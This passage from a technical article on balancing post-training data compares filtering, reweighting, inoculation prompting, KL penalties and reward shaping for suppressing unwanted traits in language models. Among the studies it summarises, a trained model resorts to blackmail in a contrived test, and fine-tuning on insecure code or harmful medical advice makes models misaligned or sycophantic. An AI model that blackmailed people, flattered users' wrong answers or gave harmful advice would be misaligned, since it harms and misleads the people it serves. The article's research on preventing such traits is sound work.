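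This is weak evidence for choosing a method by its resistance to confounds. A model that adds a needless date to every correct answer still scores full marks, so accuracy can stay steady even if the model has learned the pattern. The lower level was also not a balanced dataset. If the pairs without the pattern (90% of them at the lower level) were neutral, guessing from the pattern alone would be right 55% of the time at the lower level and 95% at the higher one, and no pair at either level would contradict the pattern. The comparison is therefore of little use for estimating how many counterexamples each method needs.

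### Discarding and reweighting

The easiest way to balance existing data is to discard or reweight examples. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), the source of the waterbird experiment described earlier, defines subsampling as randomly cutting every group to the size of the smallest. In the budget above, that would leave 4 examples in each of 16 cells, or 64 in all. Matching the number of examples of each behaviour within each kind of prompt balances the data just as well and keeps seven times as many examples.

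Reweighting keeps every example and draws those from small groups more often. With 8,000 draws split evenly over the 16 cells, each example in the smallest cells would be drawn about 125 times, so the model may memorise it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared the two methods on classifiers. In its toy example, the model learned the core feature with both methods, but reweighting worked only if training stopped at the right moment, because accuracy on the worst group fell as training continued.

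Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2024 that reweighting classes can lower worst-group accuracy as fine-tuning continues, but that whether discarding surplus examples works better depends on how the groups are distributed. Combining the two methods could work better than either alone. All of this evidence comes from classifiers with known groups. For post-training data, discarding makes most sense when the surplus examples are near-copies of one another, because the model would learn little from them.

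### Filtering and changing the teacher

Other remedies leave the correlation between the nuisance variable and the behaviour in place and act directly on the unwanted trait. They differ in what the builder has to know and supply.

| Remedy | What the builder must identify | New responses | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The nuisance variable | For cells that rewriting cannot fill | None |
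| Filtering | Examples that show the trait | None | None |
| Changing the teacher | Prompts where the trait arises | For those prompts | None |
| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait | None | A request added to prompts |
| KL penalty | Prompts where the old behaviour was right | A few hundred | An extra term in the loss |
| Reward shaping | A feature and a way to score it | None | A different reward |

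Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes a case where filtering, seemingly the simplest remedy, did almost nothing. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo 3's SFT prompts, varying the teacher that wrote the responses. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Both behaviours largely went away with OLMo 3's original responses, which came from other models.

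The researchers then looked for the prompts responsible. In 734 of the 10,000, at least one teacher's response mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's responses with OLMo's on those prompts alone removed the confusion about dates, even though Gemini's responses to the other 93% were kept. Dropping those prompts instead had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

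Deleting those prompts leaves the model with no example of how to handle dates, so it can extend whatever else it learned from Gemini's responses. Replacing the responses shows it what to do. These preliminary results favour filling cells over emptying them. Almost every replacement the researchers tried affected blackmail, so the evidence that one set of prompts was responsible is weaker for that behaviour. A third habit, distress when the model was repeatedly told it was wrong, depended little on the teacher.

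Replacement can also create a new confound. If a new teacher writes the responses about dates and the original teacher writes everything else, the student may change its whole manner whenever a date comes up. To prevent this, the builder could also give the new teacher a random share of the other prompts.

Filtering the data for one training stage can leave examples in another stage that teach the same behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues removed objectionable fan fiction from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. They then found many more such examples in the SFT data. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT together, not to reinforcement learning, so a builder who looked only at the later stages would miss most of the causes.

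Adding plenty of unrelated good data is no substitute for balancing either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Training first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat also left the model misaligned on prompts that resembled code. In both cases, the good data contained no examples of how to behave when a prompt looked like a coding task.

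### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, needs no new examples and can be selective. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French, and the model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. When "You always speak in Spanish" was added to the prompts in the Spanish half only, the trained model reliably answered in French.

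Wichers and colleagues, in the other *Inoculation Prompting*, explain the effect with a simple formula. Suppose the request alone already makes the untrained model show the trait. Training then has little left to teach, and the trait's level without the request becomes

before + k × (level in the data − level the request alone produces),

where "before" is the untrained model's level without the request, and k is the carry-over described earlier. If the trait scores 10 before training and 80 in the data, a request that produces 70 leaves it at 20 when k is 1. A request that produces no change leaves it at 80, the same as ordinary training.

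The formula also shows how inoculation can suppress a useful trait. If the same request raises a wanted trait from 20 to 50, and the data show it at 80, training brings it only to 50. Wichers and colleagues saw this when they asked for playful responses to suppress playfulness, and the model also failed to learn empathy. Playful responses tend to be warm, so the request had produced empathy too.

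They also tested inoculation on a confound in restaurant reviews, where ambiance was linked to high scores. They used Llama 3 8B and reversed the link in the test data. The best of six requests recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound, but data without the confound still worked better. Requests that named a different feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. The builder therefore has to know the confound, as in balancing, but can leave the data as it is.

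Small changes in the request's wording can greatly affect how well it works. In a task where users always proposed correct answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". An easy way to choose a request is to test which one most strongly produces the trait before training. The strength of this effect correlated with how well the request worked at 0.90 in the restaurant task, but only 0.57 in the sycophancy task.

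After inoculation, prompts that resemble the request can also still elicit the trait. Dubiński and colleagues found that even a prompt with the opposite meaning could bring it back, and *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* reports that negating the request often failed to prevent misbehaviour. Tests therefore have to include such prompts as well as ordinary ones. Balancing uses no such request, although its edits can introduce artefacts of their own.

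### A penalty for drifting from the original model

A developer can also try to keep the behaviour that a model already had. The usual tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Training then minimises

task loss + c × KL(trained model, original model),

with the second term measured only on a small set of examples of good behaviour, called alignment data. A larger c holds the model closer to its old responses there.

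In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use such data. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of good behaviour to try to stop the harm from spreading to other subjects. Simply mixing these examples into the training set slightly reduced general alignment. Giving them more weight helped but weakened what the model learned from the medical data. The KL penalty and DPO on aligned and misaligned responses gave the best trade-offs between general alignment and learning from the medical data.

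Their other experiment had the same empty cell as Africa and Mani's sycophancy data, because users never proposed a wrong greatest common divisor. Gemma 2B improved at mathematics but also confirmed wrong answers more often, including on other subjects. The alignment data contained examples of the model correcting users about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, and removing any part of an update that conflicted with the alignment data worked best, but results varied widely over six runs.

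How closely the alignment data matched the problem mattered more than the method. Only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on that topic. But those corrections are the examples missing from the original data, so a builder who has them could add them to the training set. The penalty for change is more useful when the builder has only a few of them, or cannot tell where a side effect will appear. It also depends on the original model having behaved well, so it would have helped to preserve the sycophancy that Matton and colleagues' models already had.

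### Several remedies on one dataset

Bhalla and colleagues compared filtering, inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping on Dolci. Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the unwanted trait during training, for much the same purpose as an inoculation prompt. Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r − cs, where s is a score for the unwanted feature and c sets the strength of the correction.

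The first experiments tested ways to suppress one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis. Reward shaping and filtering out individual tokens worked best overall and usually reduced accuracy only slightly. But every method also reduced other kinds of formatting, probably because the different kinds occur together and a score for one partly measures them all. Scores from the sparse autoencoder were more specific but had a weaker effect.

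The tests on refusals of harmful requests used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased these refusals without increasing needless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so it was left out of the results. Of four narrower habits, including flattery about physics, even the best method gave a statistically reliable reduction in only one, inventing links.

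These runs show that a correction aimed at one feature also affects others that occur with it. Crossing bold text with tables would give the model examples of each without the other, but it requires new responses, whereas reward shaping requires only a score. None of the runs used balanced data, so they do not show whether balancing would have done better.

### A working procedure

The evidence supports balancing a few variables carefully and randomising the rest. No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on a finished assistant, and the evidence varies from step to step.

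| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the whole mixture | Tested | Audits of Tülu 3 and Dolci identified habits that the trained models showed |
| Change the data and retrain to confirm the cause | Tested on a few behaviours | Tülu 3's invention questions, OLMo 3's teachers |
| Cross the few factors that matter | Tested for single factors, inferred for several | User's opinion (Wei and colleagues, Matton and colleagues) |
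| Randomise the rest | Mostly inferred | Rephrased system prompts, game levels |
| Keep a reversed test | Tested as a way to detect reliance | Reward models, hotel choices |

The audit has to cover the whole mixture because a dataset that is harmless alone can create a confound when combined with others, as the clean number lists did in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues. For every example, the builder should record the source, the teacher, the template, the system prompt and the position in the conversation, then count how often each occurs with each behaviour. These counts take very little work if the records exist. The builder can then search for unlisted features in the behaviours where a mistake would do the most harm.

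The builder should cross only two or three factors, to keep the number of cells manageable. Good factors to cross predict the behaviour well in the current mixture, are easy for a model to notice (such as language or layout), and would cause a serious error if the model relied on them. The builder should fill the gaps with different prompts rather than copies, and put edited text on both sides of each comparison. The builder should then randomise system prompts, names and other features that a program can assign within each behaviour.

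The reversed test should come from a different editor or source than the training data, or the model may pass by recognising the editor's habits. A builder who uses the test to choose the number of counterexamples needs a second reversed test for the final check, because repeated choices will fit the first by chance. Both precautions are inferred from ordinary experimental practice. The builder should also repeat the test after each stage of training, since later stages can strengthen an accidental correlation, as they sometimes did in Tülu 3. If a cell cannot be filled in time, inoculation prompting or reward shaping can serve as a stopgap. The test should then include prompts that resemble the inoculation request and check for changes in features close to the one penalised.
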